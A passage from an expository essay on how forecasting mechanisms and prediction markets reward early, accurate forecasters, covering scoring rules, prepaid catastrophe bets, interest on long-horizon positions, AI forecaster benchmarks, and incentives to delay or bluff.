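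In a randomized test of the method, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*) asked some people to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict real outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that people asked to guess what careful forecasters think will look at the facts. However, the researchers could only measure accuracy on questions with known answers. On questions about the year 2100, forecasters get no feedback from which a shared sense of accuracy might develop, so they might converge on last year's survey or a round number instead.

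An early dissenter does badly under this method. Suppose Ana believes a catastrophe has a 30% chance. She expects the other group to say 5%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that they will find the same evidence and say 30%. If her pay falls with the squared distance from their answer, her best report is the probability-weighted average of their possible answers, 10%. The organizer would never learn that she believed 30%, and she would gain nothing if the rest of the field adopted her view ten years later. The organizer could also record her own probability without paying for it, though she would have little incentive to work hard on that estimate.

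Self-resolving prediction markets give a dissenter more of a chance. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and enter a probability of their own. After each report the market ends with a fixed probability. The last person's report, $r$, then stands in for the answer. Someone who moved the probability from $q_0$ to $q_1$ receives

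$$r\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

which is how much she improved the log score, judged as if the event had an $r$ chance of being true. The last few people get a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the end for the final report to contain much evidence beyond their own.

If Ana moves the probability from 20% to 60% and the market later ends at 90%, she earns 0.92. If nobody moves it again, she earns 0.38. If later forecasters move it back to 20% and the market ends there, she loses 0.33. She can therefore profit from disagreeing with earlier forecasters if later ones come to agree with her before the market ends. With a 1% chance of ending after each report, a market lasts about 100 reports on average, so being proved right in 2040 would be far too late to earn her anything.

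Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that everyone is rational and starts from the same prior beliefs, and that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's once the truth is known. They note that the standard guarantees of honesty in ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions. But the common prior matters more here, because Ana depends on her successors to infer from her report what she saw, whereas in an ordinary market she could wait for the event to prove her right. If her successors disagree with her because they weigh the same arguments differently, as people often do about AI risk, they will see no new evidence in her forecast and may move the probability straight back.

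There is little evidence on how self-resolving markets work in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues say that tests of this broader family of mechanisms have been limited and their results mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. When the replications took too long, the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. The review doesn't count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders thought they were in an ordinary one. It also calls a market with no outcome behind it a bubble without fundamental value, which is a little harsh, because traders in a self-resolving market earn nothing if they all repeat the same number. But the proof shows only that honesty is one stable way to behave. If traders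 expect later arrivals to push a popular number higher, they can make money by pushing it up first.

### When nobody can collect

A market on human extinction would resolve clearly enough, but a winning Yes contract would be worthless. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a way around this, in which the optimist pays the pessimist first. The pessimist can spend the money before the world's predicted end, and pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

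The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world. If Yudkowsky dies first, the debt passes to his main heir, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

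What does the bet reveal about their beliefs? Suppose that either man could earn a return of $r$ a year after inflation, and that $p$ is the probability of the kind of catastrophe that cancels the debt. Over 13 years, the bet favours Yudkowsky if

$$100\,(1+r)^{13} > 200\,(1-p)$$

If savings earn nothing, the bet favours Caplan's opponent only if he believes that $p$ is above 50%. If they earn 2% a year, he needs to believe only that it is above 35%. At 5.5%, the bet favours him even if he thinks there is no risk, which is why Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. At 2%, Caplan's acceptance of the bet shows only that he puts the risk below 35%, though he finds the idea fanciful.

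Even these limits assume that both men care only about the money. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and is trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save it. With $100 at stake, the joke and the publicity may well have mattered more to them than the money.

A prepaid bet could reveal more if the optimist kept raising the repayment until the pessimist refused. At a 2% return, someone who would still agree to repay $400 for $100 must put the risk above 68%. A shorter wait also helps. Caplan later bet $250 against an inflation-adjusted $500 with Greg Colbourn, with the same deadline of January 2030. If six years remained, the same 2% return would imply a risk above 44%. When the stakes are large, the optimist will also want security for the repayment. But if the pessimist has to lock money away until 2030, he can't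 spend it before the world ends, which removes his reason for betting.

Prepaid bets on catastrophe can't distinguish good judges of the risk from bad ones, because pessimists lose every bet that anyone is alive to settle, whether the risk was 1% or 40%. If Caplan collects in 2030, that will be some evidence against a very high estimate of the risk, but almost none against a moderate one. If Yudkowsky turned out to be right, he would get no credit for having been early.

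Bets on the less drastic effects of AI avoid this problem, because both sides can expect to be alive to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on Yes, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. Ignoring interest and the lower value of a dollar in a much richer world, both sides break even if the probability of Yes is 20%. The question can end early only with Yes, but the stakes don't shrink if it does, and neither side can gain by overstating a probability once the odds are fixed. However, someone who expects AI to kill everyone before such growth occurs has no reason to take the Yes side.

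## What does a market pay someone who was right before the price moved?

Traders in a prediction market also win or lose money, but they can usually sell before anyone knows the outcome. The price of a contract that pays $1 on a Yes is a rough probability of Yes. Suppose Ana buys one for 20 cents on the first day. If she holds it to the end, she earns 80 cents on a Yes and loses 20 cents on a No. But if the price has reached 60 cents by month six, she can sell for a 40-cent profit, whatever happens in month ten.

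If 60% is the right probability in month six, selling doesn't change Ana's expected profit and only removes the risk. But she would make the same 40 cents by selling if 60% were far too high. Someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance can still buy at 20 cents, wait for other people to become more optimistic, and sell to them at 60. That trader has predicted what other people would believe, which is a different skill from predicting the event.

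*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan et al., 2026) separates these two skills. A trader who holds every position until resolution needs forecasts closer to the true probability than the price was, while one who keeps adjusting her position needs forecasts closer to the next price than the current one is. The second trader can find out the next day whether she was right, but the first may have to wait years. Resale is therefore useful on questions that take years to resolve. Ana could collect in 2028 on a forecast about 2040 if other traders had come to agree with it by then.

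### Paying for each change in the probability

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which profits match a scoring rule exactly. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, describe how his market scoring rule works. The market has one shared probability, which anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the new probability's score minus the old one's once the question resolves. With the log score, moving the probability of Yes from $p$ to $p'$ pays

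$$b\ln\frac{p'}{p}\ \text{ if Yes,}\qquad b\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\ \text{ if No}$$

The organizer chooses $b$, which sets the size of the stakes. Here it is $1.

A trader can't affect the old probability's score, so she gets the highest expected payment by entering the probability she believes. This assumes she trades only once. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, shows that someone who expects to trade again can sometimes gain by keeping quiet or misleading other traders at first.

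In the running example, Ana moves the market's probability from 20% to 60% on the first day. Ben reaches the same estimate in month six, when the market is already at 60%, so he has nothing to change. Cal moves the probability to 90% in month nine.

| Trader | Change | Payment if Yes | Payment if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% to 60% | +1.099 | −0.693 |
| Ben | none | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 60% to 90% | +0.405 | −1.386 |
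| Total | 20% to 90% | +1.504 | −2.079 |

The payments telescope, meaning that the intermediate probabilities cancel:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}+\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}=1.504$$

In effect, each trader pays the previous trader's score, and the organizer pays only the last trader's. The organizer's cost depends on the starting and final probabilities, and in this example it can't exceed $1.61, however many people trade. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that this avoids paying for the same information twice. If the organizer had paid each person for improving on the original 20%, the total would have been $3.70, and Ben would have earned as much as Ana even though he reached her number five months later.

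The rule rewards people for being first but ignores how long they were ahead. Ana earns 1.099 more than Ben whether he is five months behind her or five minutes. Time-averaging would give her almost no lead over someone five minutes behind. If Ana had kept her forecast to herself until the end of month five, and nobody else had moved the probability, she would still have earned 1.099, but the public would have gone five months without her forecast.

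Being first also matters more than it perhaps should. Suppose Ben had found evidence of his own in month six, independent of Ana's and just as strong. Her evidence multiplied the odds of Yes by six, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2. His would multiply them by six again, to 9 to 1, which is 90%. He would earn 0.405 for evidence as good as the evidence that earned Ana 1.099. (Other ways of dividing credit can treat the two of them equally.)

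In practice, traders usually buy and sell contracts, and software raises the price as they buy. To move the price from 20 to 60 cents, Ana buys 1.79 contracts for 69 cents, or about 39 cents each. If the answer is Yes, they pay $1.79, which gives her the $1.10 profit in the table. Cal then buys the same number for $1.39, moving the price from 60 to 90 cents. If Ana still thinks the probability is 60%, she can sell all her contracts for $1.39, which takes the price back down to 60 cents and leaves her with a profit of 69 cents whatever the answer is. If the answer is No, that profit has in effect come from Cal.

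### The same forecast can earn different profits

The two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, don't use Hanson's rule. They match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. Gu and colleagues work out how accuracy relates to profit in any such market, for a trader who sizes her bets by a formula based on the scoring rule:

$$\text{expected profit} = \text{score gap} + \text{divergence} - \text{liquidity loss}$$

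The score gap is how much better the trader's forecast is expected to score than the market price. Divergence measures how far her forecast is from the price. Liquidity loss is the extra amount she pays because her own buying pushes the price up.

In Hanson's market, the last two terms cancel. On an order book with plenty of contracts for sale at 20 cents, Ana could buy all 1.79 at that price and make $1.43 instead of $1.10 if the question resolves Yes. The extra 33 cents is a reward for disagreeing with the market.

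A market can reward the less accurate of two forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 60% and a contract costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the truth, so she has the better expected Brier score. But she bets on No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second bets on Yes and gains 10 cents. When each buys one contract, a forecast affects expected profit only by being above or below the price.

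Profit also depends on appetite for risk. Suppose two people share Ana's 60% forecast and have a dollar each. One puts it all on Yes at 20 cents and ends up with either $5 or nothing. The other, more cautious, divides the dollar in proportion to her probabilities, with 60 cents on Yes and 40 cents on No. She ends up with $3 on a Yes and 50 cents on a No. The logarithm of 3 is 1.099, which is Ana's payment under Hanson's rule, so the log score tracks how fast this cautious bettor's wealth grows. The bolder bettor makes twice the profit on a Yes from the same forecast on the same day, and someone who bet $1,000 the bolder way would make a thousand times as much as that.

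The size of the market matters too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares election markets with poll-based models by their daily Brier scores and by whether someone who believed a model could have profited by trading against Kalshi's prices. For the 2024 presidential race, the markets did better on both measures. Four markets without low betting limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three well-known models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, where lower is better. Anyone who had bet on the models would have lost money in every group of presidential contests. This is decent evidence that the two measures can agree in a busy market, though it comes from a single election in which the states tended to move together.

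In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight's model scored better than Kalshi (0.192 against 0.241), and someone who bet on the model's forecasts would have made a profit. But Kalshi opened those contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total, compared with more than $250 million on the presidential winner, so even the best House forecaster couldn't have made much from them. Betting limits also restrict what a good forecaster can earn. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the presidential race, between the other markets and the models.

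Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and had the highest returns, while people who traded only once had the lowest. That gap may be due partly to forecasting skill and partly to speed, or to skill at setting prices for other people to trade at.

### What does it cost to wait?

A trader who is right years in advance has to leave her money in the market until other people agree with her or the question resolves. Suppose savings earn 4% a year and a question resolves in five years. A dollar paid then is worth $1/1.04^5$, or about 82 cents, today. Someone who is certain that the answer is No will therefore buy No only if it costs less than 82 cents, which means Yes must cost more than about 18 cents. If Yes costs 10 cents, buying No at 90 cents would earn her 11% over the five years, while a savings account would earn her 22%.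 So she doesn't make the trade that would help correct the price, even though she is sure Yes is worthless.

Buyers of Yes have less to lose by waiting because their contracts are cheap. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, describe the imbalance with a model. Let $p$ be the price of Yes and $\beta$ the factor by which savings would grow before resolution, which is 1.22 here. A trader who believes the probability is $q$ stays out of the market if

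$$1-(1-p)\beta \;<\; q \;<\; p\beta$$

At a price of 10 cents, the lower limit is below zero, so betting on No isn't worthwhile however unlikely someone thinks the event is. The upper limit is 12.2%, so anyone who puts the chance higher than that has a reason to buy Yes. Unlikely events in the distant future can therefore stay overpriced, and likely ones can likewise stay underpriced.

The wait for a payout affects who gets credit for being early. With her 60% forecast, Ana would still find Yes worth buying at any price up to 49 cents, so a five-year wait wouldn't stop her from buying at 20. But an early sceptic of a dramatic prediction may have no profitable trade. If a contract on some AI breakthrough by 2031 costs 12 cents, the price may be that high partly because sceptics aren't trading.

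Page and Clemen tested their model on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before a market closed, but earlier, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, puts the bias Page and Clemen found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. They add that only a trader with a fairly low discount rate could have profited from it, which helps explain why it persisted.

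The cost of waiting may not explain all of this bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) found a similar pattern on Kalshi, where cheap contracts win too rarely to break even. They attribute this partly to some traders being too optimistic about their chances.

According to Maresca, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket followed in September 2025, at rates similar to those on high-yield savings accounts. This removes much of the sceptic's problem if her alternative is a savings account, but less of it if she would otherwise buy shares. The interest also depends on a position's current value, so a trader who is right too early may earn less while she waits. If she buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25, she earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

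Too few long markets have finished since then to show whether interest makes prices more accurate, so Maresca simulated some with AI traders. The markets lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest. The longer wait added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Interest also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year markets from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

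Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem. The effect on participation is easy to believe because it follows arithmetically from the wait. The finding of a small bias is less convincing because earlier experiments found that language models trade more rationally than people.

### Do the most accurate AI forecasters make the most money?

Benchmarks of AI forecasters make it possible to compare accuracy and profit on the same questions. Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena gave 23 models the same news and market prices and asked them for probabilities on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025. It then simulated a $1 bet on every contract, on whichever side looked like better value given the model's forecast. These are some of the results, with ranks that also count the market's own prices as a forecaster:

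| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Money back per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.94 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | $0.90 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.86 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.97 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.88 | 14 |

Over the full list, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.17, but much of the disagreement could be noise. The return for Claude Opus 4.1 has a margin of error of 9 cents either way, a range that includes most other models' returns. No model broke even, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first place to fourteenth when Yang and colleagues adjusted returns for how much they varied from bet to bet.

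Prophet Arena's results also depend on timing. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast well ahead of resolution. The market was clearly better in the last few hours, when traders reacted to news faster. An average over all forecasts hides the models' early advantage.

The simulated bets may also have been the wrong size. A flat $1 stake stays the same however far a model's forecast is from the price. Gu and colleagues tested several ways of sizing bets on thousands of AI forecasts and found that only their own formula reliably made accurate forecasts profitable. They also report encouraging returns from a month of live trading on Kalshi, though a month is short and one of them works for Kalshi's research arm. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) isolates the same effect by replaying an AI agent's archived Polymarket decisions with the forecasts and prices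 unchanged, varying only which bets the agent takes and how much it stakes.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. A test version of Grok was up 15.5% on 6 February but had lost 20% of its starting money by 9 March, so its apparent skill depended heavily on the date. On Polymarket, the same model won 71% of its settled bets and still lost 1.9%, while GLM-4.7 won 11% and roughly broke even. Zhang and colleagues don't report a proper score, and win rate is a poor substitute, because someone who buys contracts at 10 cents can make money by winning one time in eight.

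Even a good forecaster has little room to beat a busy market. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an AI agent's advantage over such a market is typically only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score, so a few lucky bets can easily decide who ranks first. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that one lucky guess can also improve the results on many questions at once. For example, a forecaster in 2024 might treat one result of the coming US presidential election as certain and answer every political question accordingly. If the guess is right, dozens of forecasts look excellent. The paper recommends adjusting returns for risk and testing forecasters over several separate periods.

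The same caution applies when someone offers investment profits as proof of having seen AI coming. Suppose an investor bought shares in ten chipmakers and data-centre builders in 2023 and tripled her money. These gains may amount to little more than one success, because all ten companies depend on how much the industry spends on computing. Borrowing to buy the shares would have raised her return without showing any more insight. Shares also have no resolution date, and their prices reflect interest rates, competition and what the next buyer will pay, so she may have profited by selling at the peak of a fad.

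A dated note of what an investor expected and why would be better evidence of foresight than her profit, especially if she also beat other investors in AI companies over several separate periods. People can also have foresight without profiting from it. Someone who correctly expected AI to advance quickly, but thought competition would wipe out the companies' profits, might never have bought a share.

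## Does a market reward speaking at once or waiting?

Under Hanson's rule, honest reporting is Ana's best strategy only if she trades once. If she can trade again, her first report also affects what she can earn later, because other traders learn from it.

Ban gives a simple example of how this can reward an expert for waiting. The public wants to predict a number. Every clue about it is off by the same unknown amount, and is as likely to be too high as too low. One clue isn't enough to work out the number, but two different clues are, because their average is exactly right. An expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If she publishes her first clue on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public can work out the number on Monday, and only a 25% chance that she will be the one to announce it on Tuesday. If she says nothing on Sunday,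 her chance of announcing it rises to 75%. An exact answer earns a far higher log score than an approximate one, so she waits.

She will still report honestly on Tuesday because she has no later profit to protect. A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only for each person's last report.

### When do traders bluff?

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, worked out when this happens in Hanson's market with the log score. In their basic case, Ana trades, then Ben, then Ana again. Each has private evidence and understands how the other's evidence relates to the outcome. Their expected profits add up to a fixed total, so Ana does best by keeping Ben's as low as possible.

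Whether a market rewards speaking at once or waiting depends on the evidence. Suppose a factory has made a batch of products from either good or bad materials. A product breaks in its first month 1% of the time if the materials are good and 10% of the time if they are bad, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. If you knew which materials the factory used, learning whether one customer's product broke wouldn't help you predict whether another's did. With evidence of this kind, Ana's honest report makes Ben's observation easier to guess and so less valuable. Chen and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium in such cases is for everyone to report honestly at the first opportunity.

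In an election, by contrast, each voter's choice may be independent of the others', and the choices together determine the result. Ana's report then makes Ben's evidence more valuable, so she has a reason to hold back or bluff.

A game with two coins shows how bluffing works. Ana and Ben each privately toss a fair coin, and the market is on whether both coins landed heads, so it starts at 25%. Suppose Ana gets tails, so the answer is No. She can move the probability to 0% immediately and earn 0.288. Or she can pretend to have heads by moving it to 50%, which loses her 0.405. If Ben has tails, he moves it to 0% himself and she has lost money. But if he has heads, he will raise it further, and she can profit by bringing it back down.

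If Ben trusted her completely, he would go to 100% and her profit would be unlimited. In equilibrium he knows that she pretends to have heads on a third of her tails, so he goes only to 75%. Correcting that earns her 1.386. Ben has heads half the time, so bluffing earns her 0.288 on average, exactly the same as honesty. (This version of the game lets Ana choose only between telling the truth and pretending to have heads.)

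When traders with independent evidence can keep trading indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all their evidence in a finite number of trades, though it may still come out gradually. *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets* cites a condition from Ostrovsky under which prices converge on what the combined evidence supports.

It is hard to say how often real traders wait or make false trades. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which people managed to manipulate prices and four in which prices held up well, all in markets that matched buyers with sellers. But those studies concern false trades, and a trader who waits leaves no trace in the price record. A better test would give people known evidence in a laboratory and record when they traded on it. Outside the laboratory, traders may also hurry for fear that someone else will find the same evidence, a risk the model leaves out.

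### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a more general account, using an idea from the economics of ordinary goods. Two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with tea and coffee, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with a left and right shoe.

To apply this to evidence, let $V$ be the expected score of someone who forecasts as well as possible with the evidence they have. Two pieces of evidence $A$ and $B$ are substitutes if

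$$V(A,B)-V(A)\;\le\;V(B)-V(\text{nothing})$$

so that $B$ adds no more to a forecast when you already have $A$. If the inequality goes the other way, they are complements. Chen and Waggoner's example of substitutes is a barometer reading and a look at the clouds, since either tells you much of what the other would about whether it will rain. The temperature and the dew point are complements. Neither says much alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

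At one extreme, Ana and Ben both know the answer to a question that is equally likely to be Yes or No. The first report improves the expected log score by 0.693 and the second adds nothing. At the other extreme, each has tossed a fair coin and the answer is Yes if the coins differ. The first coin revealed adds nothing and the second adds the full 0.693. The game in which both coins must land heads is a milder case of complements, in which the first coin adds 0.216 and the second 0.347.

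Chen and Waggoner prove that if the evidence consists of substitutes, in a strict sense that also covers partial hints, all traders reveal what they know before the next newcomer can trade. If it consists of complements in the same sense, they delay as long as possible. If the evidence doesn't consist of substitutes, there is always some order of trading in which at least one trader has a reason to delay or be dishonest.

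The proofs assume that different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so traders can infer from each other's reports what evidence the others have seen. The game in which the coins must differ breaks this assumption. Someone who has seen only one coin will honestly report 50% whichever way it landed, so other traders can't tell from the report which side came up.

Whether a market rewards waiting depends on the scoring rule as well as the evidence. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, give an example with a Brier-type score in which the third report is worth the most. An event has a 2% chance of happening, and each person gets an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. When worked through, their formula gives improvements in the expected score of 0.0017, 0.0041, 0.0062 and 0.0051 for the first four reports.

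One warning raises a forecast of 2% only to about 7.5%, but a second raises it to 25% and a third to 57%. Someone who expects to be first therefore has a reason to wait until two others have spoken. With the log score, each report would be worth less than the one before, because the signals, like those from the factory's customers, are independent once the outcome is known.

Ban finds a similar contrast when evidence follows a bell curve. The log score leads traders to report promptly and honestly unless their evidence is strongly correlated, while the Brier score never does if they can trade repeatedly. So two rules that are equally good at eliciting one honest forecast can differ greatly in when they elicit it. This is a reason to prefer the log score for rare events, where early warnings are most useful. But Chen and Waggoner also show that an organizer can't always find a scoring rule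 that turns the available evidence into substitutes.

### An expert with one chance to speak

People also wait because a forecast earns more when it differs from everyone else's. In *When should an expert make a prediction?*, Azar, Ban and Mansour (2016) study an expert who can make only one public forecast of a number, such as the price of a commodity on a fixed date. The public's estimate changes from day to day and reaches the true value on the last day. With $t$ days left, the variance of its error is $t$.

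The expert knows more than the public. Her quality $q$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the public's uncertainty that she can remove, so the variance of her own error is $(1-q)t$. If she would say $y$ when the public estimate is $x$, her expected reward for speaking now is

$$\frac{(y-x)^2}{2t}-\frac12\bigl[q+\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

The expert earns the first term for disagreeing with the public and the second for being more certain than they are. The second term doesn't depend on when she speaks. With $q$ = 0.5 and 100 days left, she can expect to earn 0.097 if she agrees exactly with the public and 0.597 if she is 10 points away from them.

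Her best strategy is to wait until the disagreement is large enough:

$$(y-x)^2\ge q\,\theta(t)^2$$

The threshold $\theta(t)$ has no simple formula, but Azar and colleagues calculated it for horizons of up to ten million periods. At the longest horizon, the expert should speak only when her disagreement with the public reaches about 2.5 times its typical size. She can wait for a gap this large because one that closes will probably open again, and one that widens could earn her much more.

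Better experts should wait for larger disagreements with the public before speaking. With the same time left, an expert with $q$ = 0.9 needs a gap about 1.7 times as wide as one with $q$ = 0.3 does. The better expert often disagrees with the public by a wide margin, so a gap that is rare for the weaker expert is routine for her. If both see the same gap, the weaker one may speak while the better one stays silent. Ranking experts by the date of their first public call could therefore get the order backwards. Such calls would also overstate how often experts disagree with the consensus, because experts don't publish when they agree.

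An expert gains surprisingly little by waiting. Over a horizon of $T$ days, her expected reward grows roughly like $q\ln\ln T$, which rises only from 1.9$q$ to 2.6$q$ as $T$ goes from a thousand to a million. But a small private gain is enough to delay a forecast that the public could have used. Azar and colleagues suspect that the average expert would wait for most of the available time, but they leave open both that question and what happens when several experts compete.

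### What changes when she can revise?

*The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) covers the case where the same expert can forecast as often as she likes. She should then forecast truthfully at every opportunity. She no longer has to save her one chance for a big disagreement, because she can report a small one today and a larger one next week. Her total expected reward grows like $\tfrac{q}{2}\ln t$, so for an expert with $q$ = 0.5, doubling the number of days adds about 0.17.

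She could still try to mislead the public and then collect a reward for correcting them, but in this model she would lose by doing so. By the time she corrects the lie, the public's own news has already corrected part of it, so she earns back less than she lost by telling it. This result depends on both her and the public continually getting new information that nobody could have predicted from the old. In the Sunday and Tuesday example, the clues fit together exactly, and staying silent earns more.

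The result also requires a fixed schedule of opportunities to speak. Ban and colleagues point out that if the expert may speak again only when her last forecast was far enough from the public's, she may exaggerate to get another turn. Television producers create much the same incentive when they invite back only guests with startling opinions.

A forecasting site can easily remove one reason for delay by letting people revise at set times. The proof assumes that the public knows exactly how good the expert is. A newcomer with a reputation to build may care more about looking well informed than about the score on any one forecast.

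### When the race costs more than it is worth

People report promptly when their pieces of information are substitutes, but a market can also make them hurry too much. Schoenebeck and colleagues give the example of "courtsiders", who attend tennis matches and send the score to gamblers a few seconds before the broadcast reaches everyone else. The US Open once ejected 20 of them. In financial markets, a company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for messages between New York and Chicago from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds. Prices would have reflected the same news moments later.

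Hanson's rule encourages people to race for information because it pays the first person to report it, however short their lead. Suppose a piece of information is worth $100 to the public, and the market pays $100 for it. Every dollar spent searching adds two percentage points to the chance of finding it, so $50 guarantees success. A single searcher would spend $50 and leave society $50 better off. If two people compete, each spends $50 for an even chance of winning $100. Together they spend $100, exactly what the information is worth, so society gains nothing overall.

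This is a case of Schoenebeck and colleagues' result that competition can use up the whole social gain. They state it for any two or more competitors, but the result holds only when there are enough of them. If $33 guaranteed success, two competitors would leave a gain of about $33, and a third would use that up. When extra spending brings diminishing returns, the gain shrinks towards zero as the number of competitors grows.

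The result assumes that everyone is looking for the same fact and that one report reveals it completely. Research on a difficult long-range question rarely fits these assumptions, since a second person reading the same documents may notice something new. The waste should be worst for facts that are easy to check and about to become public, like a tennis score.

### Paying less for later trades

Dimitrov and Sami proposed a remedy for bluffing, which Chen and colleagues analyse: shrink the payments as the market goes on. Choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Whoever makes the $i$-th trade, moving the probability of Yes from $p$ to $p'$, receives

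$$\delta^{\,i-1}\ln\frac{p'}{p}\ \text{ if Yes,}\qquad \delta^{\,i-1}\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\ \text{ if No}$$

Honesty is still the best policy for each trade on its own, because the discount multiplies the trade's whole payment. The discount also discourages bluffing, because a bluffer loses money at nearly full value and wins it back later at a discount. In the game where both coins must land heads, suppose the discount halves the payment for Ana's second trade. By the same arithmetic as before, she would bluff on only one in fifteen of her tails, instead of one in three, and Ben would trust her enough to go to 94%.

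Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule the market's probability approaches the probability that all the evidence supports, and that the expected gap shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. The proof covers two risk-neutral traders who have independent evidence, receive all of it before trading begins, and then take turns forever. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Axelrod and colleagues in which discounting encouraged people to trade earlier. This is promising evidence from real traders, but the experiment used a parimutuel market, where the winners share a common pool, instead of Hanson's rule.

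Discounting has a drawback when news arrives late. If payments shrank by 10% a month, Cal's profit for moving the probability from 60% to 90% in month nine would fall from 0.405 to 0.174. If he had acted on information that nobody could have had before month nine, the discount would only make him less willing to look for it.

Dimitrov and Sami's rule reduces bluffing but doesn't eliminate it. Ban's alternative weights each forecast's score by the forecast's date, so the old and new probabilities in a trade get different weights. A steep enough penalty for lateness turns the traders' evidence into substitutes. Ban proves that, under fairly mild conditions, all traders then report promptly and honestly, except when their evidence fits together exactly, as the clues do in the Sunday and Tuesday example.

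Ban also considers two simpler schemes. Paying everyone according to the final forecast makes them honest, but gives them no reason to hurry and rewards people who contribute nothing. Paying each person only the lowest of their scores encourages them to forecast just once, which brings back the expert's reason to wait.

### Paying for the time a report was useful

Schoenebeck and colleagues tackle delay and wasteful racing together with what they call a Marginal Value Prediction market. Each person reports once, and states how strongly their evidence favours Yes instead of giving a probability. The market multiplies the current odds by that strength. For every participant, it also keeps a shadow probability that leaves out that person's report. Once the answer is known, each person receives the difference between the real and shadow scores, added up over time:

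$$\text{reward}_i=\int\bigl[S(p(t))-S(\tilde p_i(t))\bigr]\,h(t)\,dt$$

Here $S$ is a proper score, $p(t)$ is the market's probability, $\tilde p_i(t)$ is the shadow probability without person $i$, and $h(t)$ is the value of having a good forecast at time $t$.

Suppose Ana reports evidence favoring Yes by six to one on the first day, and Ben reports independent evidence of the same strength at the start of month six. The market goes from 20% to 60% and then to 90%, and the answer is Yes. With the log score and equal weight on all ten months, Ana earns at a rate of 1.099 for the first five months, when the market would have been at 20% without her report. After that, she and Ben each earn at a rate of 0.405, because removing either report would leave the market at 60%. Ana finishes with 0.752 and Ben with 0.203. If Ben had reported five minutes after Ana, their scores would have been almost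 equal.

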